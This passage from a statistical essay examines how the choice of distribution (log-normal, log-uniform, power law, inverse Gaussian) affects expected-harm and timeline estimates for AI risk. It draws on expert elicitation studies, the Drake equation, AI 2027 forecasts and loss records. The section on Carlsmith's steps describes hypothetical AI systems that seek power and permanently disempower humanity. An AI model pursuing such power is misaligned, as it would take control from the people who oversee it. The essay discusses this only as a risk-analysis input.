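|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 78 | 110 |
| 20,000 | 254 | 560 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,900 | 25,000 |

The log-scale figures use a lower limit of 0.02, which barely affects them. The log-normal with the same three percentiles has a mean of 53, lower than any figure in the table. The answer depends heavily on the upper limit, which the expert hasn't given. It also depends on the choice of scale, unlike when the log-mean and log-spread are known.

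The flat steps are also hard to believe. With a limit of 2,000, the density in ln x falls ninefold at exactly 200 attempts, although 200 is just where the expert's interval ended. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a well-established way to combine expert judgements, fills in the shape between percentiles this way, relative to a scale and range that the analyst chooses. That is reasonable for scoring and combining experts, but it isn't a good way to find the mean of a factor with a long tail.

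Maximizing entropy with the kind of information experts provide doesn't produce a log-normal. Most people would prefer a smooth curve, and a log-normal is a sensible one, but smoothness is an extra assumption about the factor.

### The same percentiles with different means

The table below compares the means of three distributions that are symmetrical on the log scale. In each column, all three have the same median and 90% interval. Each mean is given as a multiple of the median.

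| Distribution | Interval ratio 10 | Interval ratio 100 | Interval ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 1.30 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Log-normal | 1.28 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Log-Laplace | 1.33 | infinite | infinite |

For example, if the median is 10 and the 90% interval is 0.32 to 316, the mean is about 60 for the log-uniform, 91 for the log-normal and infinite for the log-Laplace. An expert who gives only the median and interval has given no reason to prefer one of these means over the others.

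Asking the expert for the 99th percentile as well could help choose between these distributions. In that example, the 99th percentile is about 430 for the log-uniform, 1,300 for the log-normal and 3,500 for the log-Laplace. An expert with any sense of outcomes that rare could rule out at least one of them, though perhaps few people have that sense about AI misuse.

At an interval ratio of 10, the log-uniform has a slightly higher mean than the log-normal, even though it has no probability beyond 3.6 times the median. The log-uniform has more probability just below the 95th percentile, and for a narrow interval this outweighs the log-normal's longer tail.

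The effect is much larger when the expert gives only the two ends of the interval. For a 90% interval of 0.5 to 50, the log-normal has a mean of 13.3 and the normal distribution has a mean of 25.3. Yet the log-normal's 99th percentile is 130 and the normal's is 60. The normal has the higher mean because its median is 25 instead of 5. (It also puts nearly 5% of its probability below zero, so it is a bad choice for a positive factor.)

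The same thing happens with distributions that people do use. The earlier PERT, with a minimum of 0, a mode of 100 and a 95th percentile of 1,000, has a mean of about 400. A log-normal with the same mode and 95th percentile has a lower mean, about 340, but a higher 99th percentile, 1,850 compared with 1,290. If the 90% interval for a chance of success is 1% to 90%, a beta distribution has a mean of 37%, compared with 24% for the log-normal.

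When the 95th percentile is fixed, a heavier tail doesn't necessarily mean a higher expected value. Replacing a log-normal with a bounded distribution may raise or lower expected harm, depending on what else the analyst holds fixed, so the log-normal isn't necessarily more cautious than SaferAI's bounded distributions. But when the median is fixed and the interval spans three or more orders of magnitude, the tail dominates the expected value, and a PERT distribution can't represent such an interval.

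The largest avoidable error in these examples comes from not knowing the median. An interviewer can avoid this by asking the expert for the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against asking only for a "best guess", partly because nobody can tell which kind of average the expert means.

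### How often the intervals contain the truth

All of these calculations assume that the expert is well calibrated, meaning that nine out of ten of their 90% intervals contain the true value. According to *The Effect of Confidence Interval Construction on Judgment Accuracy*, Budescu and Du found in 2007 that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right and their 50% intervals too wide.

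This suggests asking for a 70% interval and calculating the wider one from it, but that calculation again requires assuming a distribution. Suppose the median is 20 attempts and a well-calibrated 70% interval is 4 to 100. A log-normal then has a 95th percentile of 257 and a mean of 67, while a log-Laplace has a 95th percentile of 434 and an infinite mean. Asking for a narrower interval makes the expert's answer more reliable but leaves more of the tail to the analyst's assumptions.

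Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol on questions with checkable answers. In 2016 they asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as wind speed, water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They converted all the intervals to 80% confidence. The groups' combined intervals typically contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% after discussion.

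The improvement after discussion amounts to one more correct interval out of 13, the number of questions that could be scored. There was also no control group that revised its answers without a discussion. The clearest benefit was in catching blunders. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, noticed the mistake during the discussion, and changed the prediction to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The error in the original prediction is a hundred times larger than anything an adjustment for overconfidence would normally correct.

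People regularly monitor the reef, so participants could look up past values for many of the questions. Nobody can look up past values for the number of groups that would attempt an AI-assisted catastrophe, and experts are unlikely to be better calibrated there.

If an interval is too narrow, an analyst can widen it until such intervals would contain the truth at the stated rate. For a log-normal, this means increasing the log-spread while keeping the median fixed. The table shows how the mean number of attempts depends on how often stated 90% intervals actually contain the truth, for two such intervals with a median of 20.

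| How often the stated 90% interval contains the truth | Mean for 6.3 to 63 | Mean for 2 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 53 |
| 80% | 30 | 100 |
| 70% | 37 | 236 |
| 50% | 86 | 6,800 |

Overconfidence therefore does little harm when the interval is narrow and much more when it is wide. In the reef study's first round, intervals that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 69% of the time, which implies a log-spread about 21% too small. Correcting for that raises the mean for the interval of 2 to 200 attempts from 53 to 95. Using the second-round figure of 77% raises it only to 61. The two rounds differ by one question out of 13, so an analyst can't estimate the right amount of widening from a study this small.

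Simulated experts don't avoid the problem. Murray and colleagues told the model "Historically you have been overconfident", but the simulated experts still varied less than the human ones. More recent models have similar trouble even when they have data. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, only 46% of GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true effect. Across the twelve models tested, 72% of the intervals that missed were centred reasonably close to the truth but were too narrow, so widening them would help. These are statistical intervals calculated from data, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's judgement of an unknown number of attackers.

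Averaging experts' percentiles can make intervals too narrow even if each expert is well calibrated. Cooke and colleagues give the example of one expert with a 90% interval of 0 to 1 and another with an interval of 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very improbable. Mixing the two distributions instead keeps probability on both experts' ranges. In one of their real cases, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, whereas the median of the equally weighted mixture was close to the true number, 200.

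Averaging experts' percentiles for each factor can change the mean of a product, though it doesn't change the mean of a single factor, which is itself an average over all the percentiles. Suppose one expert expects 1 attack with 1 death, and another expects 10 attacks with 10 deaths each. Averaging each factor separately gives 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30 deaths. If the analyst takes both numbers from the same expert each time, the answer is the average of 1 and 100, or about 50. SaferAI's simulations take both numbers from the same expert, which seems right, since an expert who expects more attacks may also expect worse ones for the same reasons.

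Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examines how large experts' errors are as well as how often they miss. The data are 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, all with known answers. Measured as a fraction of the true value, the errors have such a fat tail that their average does not stabilize as more forecasts are added. On an overlapping collection of 49 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of about 1,470 times the true value, while using the medians of the mixed distributions gave an average error of only 3.8 times.

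The enormous errors in Cooke's data don't show that experts' upper tails should be fatter than a log-normal's, because this measure of error can be that large only for overestimates. An expert who guesses 1 when the truth is 1,000 has an error of just under 1, while an expert who guesses 1,000 when the truth is 1 has an error of 999. To learn how far harm could exceed an expert's 95th percentile, an analyst would need the ratio of the true value to that percentile in cases where the true value was higher.

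## What simulations of AI forecasts show

Once each factor has a distribution, an analyst can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives the whole distribution of the product, including its mean. The main estimates in some well-known AI forecasts depended heavily on how the forecasters handled uncertainty, but the choice between a log-normal and another distribution was rarely the main reason.

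### The Drake equation

AI forecasters took one version of the method from Sandberg and colleagues, who used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, as a product of seven factors. The first three are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets and the number of habitable planets around each such star. The other four are the shares of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a detectable civilization lasts.

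The first analysis split dozens of published estimates of N into their factors, then built new estimates by taking each factor from a randomly chosen publication. The new estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% of them were below 1. Almost two thirds of the original estimates were above 100. If N is 100, the chance of an otherwise empty galaxy is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Allowing for uncertainty makes an empty galaxy quite plausible, because so many of the new estimates are below 1.

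The simulated distribution was far from log-normal. In the simulation, the chance that N is below 1 was 30%, compared with 18% for a log-normal with the same median and mean. The chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, a value low enough to leave humanity alone in the observable universe, was 10% in the simulation but would be about 1 in 27 million under the log-normal. The simulated chance was so much higher because some publications gave extremely low values for single factors.

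Sandberg and colleagues chose the distributions for the second analysis themselves. Six factors are log-uniform, and the seventh, the share of habitable planets that develop life, depends on a log-normal rate. The rate has a median of one origin of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N is 27 million, the median is 0.32, and N has a 52% chance of being below 1.

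The mean of that log-normal is about 10²⁸⁷⁸ origins of life per planet. This absurd number doesn't distort the results, because the model converts the rate into a probability that life arises at least once, which can't exceed 1. The probability is close to 1 in about half of the simulations and practically zero in most of the rest. Fifty orders of magnitude of uncertainty therefore only halve the mean of N, compared with assuming that life always arises.

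The mean of 27 million can also be calculated without a simulation. The factors are independent, so it should equal the product of their means, which is about 28 million.

Sandberg and colleagues report that replacing the log-uniforms with log-normals doesn't change their conclusion about which factors are probably small. It would greatly change the mean, however. They give a civilization's lifetime a log-uniform distribution from 100 to 10 billion years. A log-normal with the same 5th and 95th percentiles has a mean of about 330 billion years, many times the age of the universe, and would raise the mean of N about 600-fold. Yet the chance that N is below 1 would only fall from 52% to about 51%. The upper tail therefore matters much more for estimating expected harm than for estimating whether the galaxy is empty.

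### Carlsmith's six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a report called *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and understand their strategic situation.
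2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage.
5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the total to about 10%.

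Bates applied the resampling method to a modified version of these steps for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, and said it would change direction substantially if the figure were below 3%. Bates therefore assumed that AGI is developed and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. The survey had 42 respondents recruited from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

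| Step, given the previous ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
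| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each took the answer to every question from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the six answers. The headline result was 1.6%. About half of the simulated probabilities were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Bates explains the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% by pointing out that low and high answers don't cancel. One answer of 10% cuts the product to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again, because even 100% leaves it unchanged. This is a good explanation of why so many of the simulated probabilities are low, but it can't explain the fall in the average. The simulations draw the probability of each step independently, so if 18.7% were the product of ordinary means, the simulated probabilities should also have averaged about 18.7%.

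The explanation is that the averages in the table, like the 1.6%, are *geometric means of odds* rather than ordinary (arithmetic) means. To calculate one, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. The result is usually higher than the arithmetic mean when most of the answers are above 50% and lower when most are below. For example, answers of 50%, 90% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 80% and a geometric mean of odds of 91%. For 0.1%, 1% and 30%, the arithmetic mean is 10.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.6%.

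Using the geometric mean of odds raised the averages for the individual steps, where most answers were above 50%, and lowered the average of the simulated products, most of which were far below 50%. With arithmetic means throughout, the six step averages multiply to 9.74% and the 5,000 simulated products average 9.65%, a difference which chance can easily explain. The gap between 18.7% and 1.6% looks like an effect of uncertainty, but it comes from using the geometric mean at two different stages.

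### Betting odds and pooled opinions

Critics of the essay argued that 9.7% is the relevant figure for anyone who has to bet. If the simulated probabilities describe the worlds people might live in, the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the chances in those worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. The 5% of simulations with a risk of at least 50% alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is more than 1.6%.

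Suppose an event is equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance of happening, and nobody can find out which. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9.1%. An insurer who relied on it might charge $10 for a policy that pays $100 if the event happens, but would pay out $25.50 per policy on average.

The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to pool several people's opinions about the same event. If they all see new evidence and agree on how strongly it favors the event, each multiplies their odds by the same number, and the geometric mean of their odds changes by that factor too. Averaging their probabilities doesn't have this property, and it lets one alarmed forecaster dominate. If one of ten says 90%, the average can't be below 9%. Supporters of the geometric mean add that it has scored better on past forecasting questions.

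Extremely low answers can pull the pooled figure down sharply. A single answer of 0% would make it zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. As a result, an answer of 99.9% counts as higher than an answer of 100%. Dropping roughly the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step raises the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

The defense of pooling applies to real people's forecasts, but most of Bates's simulated forecasts combine answers from several people. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and pooling the products gives 2.3%. When asked directly, the same people gave answers that pool to 23.2%. Bates considers the respondents fairly consistent because 23.2% is close to 18.7%, but under the same pooling method, their direct answers imply about ten times as much risk as their step-by-step answers. This gap is probably a bigger problem for the essay than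 the choice of average, because the survey doesn't clearly establish what its respondents believe.

An analyst can reasonably pool experts' opinions about a factor using the geometric mean of their odds, then take the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. Using the geometric mean at the last stage would undo step 5 of the log-normal argument, because the geometric mean of a log-normal is its median.

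The simulated probabilities aren't log-normal. Their median is just under 3%, almost twice their geometric mean of 1.6%, whereas in a log-normal the two are equal. The logarithm of the product is skewed towards low values because each step's probability can be far below 100% but never above it.

### Mixing different people's answers

Drawing each step from a different respondent can also lower the mean, as averaging experts' estimates separately for each factor can. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together gives products with an arithmetic mean of 17.3%, compared with 9.7% when the simulation mixes answers from different respondents. Missing answers may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably arises because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated.

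Whether mixing is a mistake depends on why the answers are correlated. Mixing removes a bias if some people just tend to give higher numbers than others to every question. But people may give higher numbers because they expect AI to be more capable, which would make several steps more likely at once. Mixing would then remove a real correlation between the steps. This second explanation seems at least as plausible as the first.

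The spread of the simulated probabilities measures disagreement among respondents, which isn't the same as a spread of possible worlds. This is a further problem for Bates's conclusion that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Someone who thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss decades from now would put the risk at 50%. So would someone who thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Only the second person believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds, but the survey records the same answer for both.

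Bates recommends preparing separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds and spending more to find out which one is real. That could be good advice if some discoverable fact, such as how hard alignment is, separates the two. But a distribution made by shuffling survey answers isn't evidence that such a fact exists.

### Uncertainty about each step

Another group of researchers, working on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, turned Carlsmith's six steps into an interactive model using the commercial software Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The model can also replace each probability with a logit-normal distribution whose width matches the spread of the reviewers' answers.

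With each step's median fixed at Carlsmith's number, increasing the uncertainty lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean risk falls only slightly. It falls because the mean of each step's logit-normal distribution moves towards 50% as the distribution widens.

The fall in the median depends on how the analyst frames the question. Suppose that catastrophe requires six things to happen, and that each has a probability of either 20% or 80%, with equal chances. The median risk is 0.4%, but the mean is 1.6%, the same as if each step had a known probability of 50%. Now suppose instead that survival requires six things to happen, with the same uncertainty about each. The median risk becomes 99.6% and the mean 98.4%. Uncertainty lowers the median risk in the first case and raises it in the second, but it doesn't change the mean in either case.

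Analysts disagree about which framing suits AI. Carlsmith lists steps that must all occur for catastrophe to happen, so his estimate of the risk is too low if he leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Others think many things must go right for humanity to survive, which tends to make their estimates too high if people could survive in some way nobody has listed. The choice of framing can change the estimate far more than the choice of distribution for each step.

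Log-normals would give a higher mean risk here, but much of the increase would come from impossible values. If each of Carlsmith's six probabilities were the median of an independent log-normal with a log-spread of 0.5, the mean risk would rise from 5% to 11%, because the medians are held fixed and a log-normal's mean is higher than its median. The distribution for the last step, with a median of 95%, would have 46% of its probability above 100%.

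### The doubling time in AI 2027

The disputed forecast that most directly involves a log-normal is about timing, not harm. AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes better than people at AI research within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, part of the scenario's supporting research, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

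One of the forecasters' two models first estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps in ability, such as working with large codebases or without feedback. The forecasters modeled the size of most gaps as log-normal and chose an 80% interval for each. The log-normal shape makes the median the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. They sampled the gap sizes with a positive correlation because if one ability is hard to achieve, the others probably are too.

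The dispute was about how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles once AI has reached the top of RE-Bench. The forecasters used a log-normal for the doubling time, with a 10th percentile of half a month and a 90th percentile of 18 months. Its median is 3 months and its mean is 8 months. The log-spread is 1.40, the same as for the interval of 2 to 200 attempts. In a timing forecast, the lower tail is the worrying one, because a short doubling time brings the superhuman coder sooner.

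A critic objected that a log-normal gives far too much probability to very short doubling times, and proposed an inverse Gaussian instead, which describes how long a randomly fluctuating quantity with a steady upward drift takes to reach a given level. When the inverse Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the log-normal, its 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.44 and 18.7 months, almost the same as the log-normal's. The table compares the two distributions, in months.

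| | 1st percentile | 10th | Median | 90th | 99th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.12 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 18 | 78 | 8.0 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 18.7 | 95 | 8.0 |

The inverse Gaussian has less probability at the extreme low end, as the critic said, but more at moderately short doubling times. It gives a 29% chance of a doubling time under a month, compared with 22% for the log-normal. Switching to the inverse Gaussian would therefore not remove the fast scenarios the critic found implausible.

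Replacing the log-normal with an inverse Gaussian of the same mean and standard deviation would not change the average speed of progress either. Speed, in doublings per month, is 1 divided by the doubling time. For both distributions, the average speed is (1 + s²/m²)/m, where m is the mean doubling time and s is its standard deviation. Here that gives 0.89 doublings a month, about seven times the rate implied by a doubling time of 8 months.

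The critic's next objection, that the distribution is too wide, is better. Before AI reaches the top of RE-Bench, the model's doubling time has an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Afterward, the interval is 0.5 to 18 months. The median falls from 4.7 months to 3, but the mean rises from 5.4 to 8, so it isn't clear whether progress speeds up in the model. The 10th percentile becomes a fifth as long, mostly because the forecasters are less certain about the later period. If the later interval were 1 to 9 months, the median would still be 3, but the 10th percentile would double and the average rate would fall from 0.89 to 0.48 doublings a month.

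The matched inverse Gaussian example shows that the log-normal's shape doesn't explain fast scenarios that any distribution of that width would produce. It doesn't show that shape is unimportant in general, because fixing the mean and variance removes most of the possible difference in averages, and an analyst who knows only two percentiles has fixed neither.

### Assumptions about growth

Other parts of the model affected the forecast more than the shape of this distribution could. Their simpler model extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, starting from tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate of the task length needed was 10 years of work, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Reaching 10-year tasks takes about 16 doublings, or roughly 6 years if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

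However, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings would then take less than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI reaches 10-year tasks in about 37 months and 1,200-year tasks in about 41, so the upper tail of the required task length hardly matters. If every doubling took 4.5 months, going from 10-year to 1,200-year tasks would take more than 2½ years.

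In December 2025 the forecasters reported that a coding mistake had also made the model's median arrival date for the superhuman coder about 9 months too early. The model assumes that AI gradually speeds up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. If the speed-up is 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end, it should be 1.87 times at the halfway point, but the code used 3.06.

Lifland's median date had already moved once, in May 2025, from 2028 to 2030 in the model with the gaps and from 2027 to 2029 in the simpler model. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models and predicted full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than they had. The developers attributed much of the change to expecting AI to help less with AI research before coding is fully automated.

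A 2026 version relies mainly on a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In one forecaster's median case, AI currently doubles their speed, the excess over normal speed doubles every 5 months, and full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The main advantage of this measure is that the speed-up needed for full automation is much less uncertain than the required task length, which could be anywhere from 1 month to 1,200 years. The forecasters reduced this uncertainty by finding a better quantity to extrapolate, which they could not have done by choosing a different distribution.

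One of the forecasts also adjusts the tail directly. In a quarter of its simulations, the step from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work must take at least 6 months, in case the model leaves out bottlenecks. This minimum limits the lower tail much as capping deaths at the world population limits the upper tail, but the 6 months is a guess.

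## What records of past losses show about tails

Records of past storms, attacks and equipment failures show variation between events or years, rather than an analyst's uncertainty about a fixed number. They are therefore most relevant to a factor like deaths per attack, whose mean depends on how often the worst attacks happen.

### Storm losses

Medina and Wei (2026), in *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk*, study bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster is costly enough. As a case study, they fit three distributions to the yearly cost of severe storms in the United States from 1980 to 2024. They have exact totals for 40 of the 45 years and know only that the other five were below $1 billion. The distributions are a log-normal, a Weibull (which has a thinner tail than the log-normal), and a Lomax (which has a power-law tail). In a power-law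 tail, each tenfold increase in the loss divides the chance of exceeding it by about the same number.

The Weibull scores best on Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The Lomax is 1.70 points behind and the log-normal 1.94. Since all three have two parameters, the data are about 2.6 times as probable under the fitted Weibull as under the fitted log-normal. This is weak evidence for the Weibull, and a separate goodness-of-fit test rejects none of the three.

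Medina and Wei choose the Lomax partly because its tail is eventually the heaviest, which they consider "more conservative". It also gives simple formulas, and its density falls steadily as losses rise from zero, which they require and which rules out the log-normal. But with their fitted parameters, the Lomax tail becomes the heavier of the two only above about $100 trillion, which is roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The log-normal gives a higher chance of exceeding any amount from about $20 billion up to that point. For example, the chance of a year above $100 billion is 1.7% under the log-normal and 0.6% under the Lomax. The log-normal's mean is also higher, at $14.0 billion compared with $11.9 billion.

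The data contain too few extreme years to show whether the log-normal or the Lomax better describes the tail. The costliest year on record had losses of $55.7 billion. The chance of seeing no year above $100 billion in 45 years is 45% under the log-normal and 77% under the Lomax, so seeing none favors the Lomax by less than 2 to 1. If storms never changed, it would take roughly 400 to 600 years of counting years above $100 billion to get 20-to-1 evidence for one distribution over the other. Ordinary years largely determine which distribution fits best, but they provide little information about the far tail.

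The median annual storm loss, however, rose from $1.5 billion in 1980–1994 to $22.5 billion in 2010–2024, after adjusting for inflation. The log-normal fitted to the whole period has a log-spread of 1.39, but much of that comes from the upward trend. For the last 15 years alone, the log-spread is about 0.5. A log-normal fitted to those years has a mean of $26 billion and a 0.2% chance of exceeding $100 billion. Using only recent years nearly doubles the expected loss and cuts the chance of exceeding $100 billion to a tenth, a bigger change than switching from the log-normal to the Lomax.

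### Deaths in terrorism and war

Terrorism provides a much larger sample. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* covers 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968, which killed 4.35 people on average and 2,749 at most. It fits a power law to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. The density falls as the death toll to the power −2.38, so attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. The power law passes a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.94, while the log-normal fails at the 5% level.

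If the power law continues beyond the deadliest attack on record, attacks deadlier than that one account for about 13% of expected deaths from attacks that kill at least 12 people. The distribution has a finite mean, but its variance is infinite unless deaths per attack are capped.

The rejection of the log-normal is weaker evidence about the tail than it sounds. The power law starts at 12 deaths, a cutoff estimated from the data, so it ignores 94% of the attacks. A fair comparison would also let the log-normal start at a cutoff estimated from the data. With 9,101 observations, the test can also reject a curve that is wrong by about 1.4 percentage points anywhere, including among attacks with one or two deaths. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, which also rejects the log-normal, warns that such tests are sensitive to the range and number of observations.

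Wars give similar results. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* rejects the log-normal but not the power law for the wars in Afghanistan, Colombia and Iraq. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives power-law exponents of around 2.5 for single events within a war and between 1.5 and 1.7 for total deaths in whole wars. A power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite mean unless something caps the number of deaths.

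The difference between attacks and wars matters for any estimate that multiplies the number of attacks by the deaths in each. A finite mean number of deaths per attack doesn't guarantee a finite mean per war, because the number of attacks and their typical size also vary between wars. The 2019 paper simulates wars in which deaths per attack follow power laws with different exponents around 2.5, and the total deaths per war have exponents in the range observed for real wars.

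The cap then has a large effect on the mean, as in the earlier example with five past attacks. If wars with at least 1,000 deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1.6, the mean is about 230,000 deaths with a cap of 80 million and about 1.4 million with a cap of 8 billion.

### Cyber losses

The log-normal does better on cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that the log-normal, the generalized Pareto and the log-logistic fit better than the other distributions tested. The log-logistic has a power-law tail, and the generalized Pareto can have one. For losses from malicious data breaches, only the log-normal passes the goodness-of-fit test, with a p-value of 0.92. For unauthorized contact or disclosure, none of the three passes.

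Cyber losses are extremely uneven. In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), the mean loss is about 160 times the median and higher than the 90th percentile. A log-normal with that mean-to-median ratio has a log-spread of about 3.2 and an interval ratio of about 36,000, far larger than the ratio for most of the intervals experts give for AI risk.

The largest losses in that paper are rarer than a log-normal or a power law would predict. Of the losses, 5% exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. A log-normal that matches the first two figures would put 0.30% above $1 billion, and a power law would put 0.39% there. The difference could be chance, since even among 5,000 losses, 0.17% is only eight or nine. It could also be because companies can't lose much more than they are worth.

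Limits are clearer for stolen data. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) examines the number of identities exposed in hacks since 2014. A log-normal tail, which has no maximum, fits as well as a Pareto tail with an upper limit. The paper puts the largest possible breach at tens of billions of identities, and breaches of more than a billion have already happened. It estimates that the chance of exceeding a given size falls as that size raised to a power between −0.3 and −0.4. With an exponent of −0.35, raising the limit tenfold multiplies the mean by about 4.5.

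An analyst can also use different distributions for ordinary and extreme losses. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses a log-normal for most losses and a generalized Pareto for the largest, with an exponential section between them. In the Pareto tail, the probability of a loss larger than x falls as x^−1.24. The mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so halving the typical error in the average of past losses takes about 36 times as much data, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite.

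### Nuclear failure rates

The failure rates of reactor parts are a closer precedent for a prior on an AI risk factor, because analysts had to assign distributions to rates they couldn't measure well and then combine those distributions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first major application of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident from the chances of the failures that lead to it.

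For the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), analysts collected failure rates from the military, NASA, other industries and nuclear plants. For each type of part, they chose a range that covered about 90% of the data points and used its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a log-normal distribution. Squiggle treats a user's interval in much the same way.

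Most ranges were one to two orders of magnitude wide. For example, the range for the chance that a diesel generator would fail to start was 1% to 10%, and the range for its failure rate while running in an emergency was 0.0003 to 0.03 per hour. The ranges mainly described variation among 100 reactors, although the study allowed readers to treat them as Bayesian priors.

The analysts needed results accurate only to about an order of magnitude, and found that it made little difference whether a range covered 85%, 90% or 95% of the probability. If the top of the range is 100 times the bottom, the mean of the log-normal is 3.6, 2.7 or 2.0 times the median, respectively, a small difference by that standard. Dependence between failures mattered more. An operator might repeat a mistake on several valves, or one accident might damage several systems, and such common causes had a "very significant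 effect" on the final risk figures.

Later operating experience changed the estimated failure rates but didn't settle the shape of their distributions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, published in 2007, uses data mostly from 1998 to 2002 and finds that parts had generally become more reliable since the 1970s and 1980s. A range based on old data would have overstated many later failure rates, but this doesn't show that the 1975 ranges were wrong at the time, because the plants improved.

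The 2007 report's tests of which distribution fitted best were inconclusive, partly because often more than 90% of the components had no failures. The report replaced the log-normal with beta distributions for the chance of failure on demand and gamma distributions for failure rates over time. Both stay within the possible range of these quantities and are easy to update with new data. Idaho National Laboratory kept both in its 2020 update.

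Switching from a log-normal to a gamma distribution can lower the far tail while raising the mean. If both have a 90% interval of 2 to 200, the gamma's 99th percentile is 316, compared with 519 for the log-normal, but its mean is 63 instead of 53. Even with decades of operating records, the nuclear analysts chose between these distributions largely for convenience.

### Thresholds in AI systems

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a mechanism that could give AI losses a heavy tail. Some quantity, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on a system, varies at random. The system is stable and there is no loss while that quantity is below a critical value, but above it the system moves to a different state and the loss can be very large. Unlike a log-normal, this model can give a substantial probability to a loss of exactly zero.

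Perrier derives the chance of a large loss from the chance that the quantity exceeds its critical value by a given margin. If the loss grows as the margin to the power k, then

P(loss > y) = P(margin > c·y^(1/k)),
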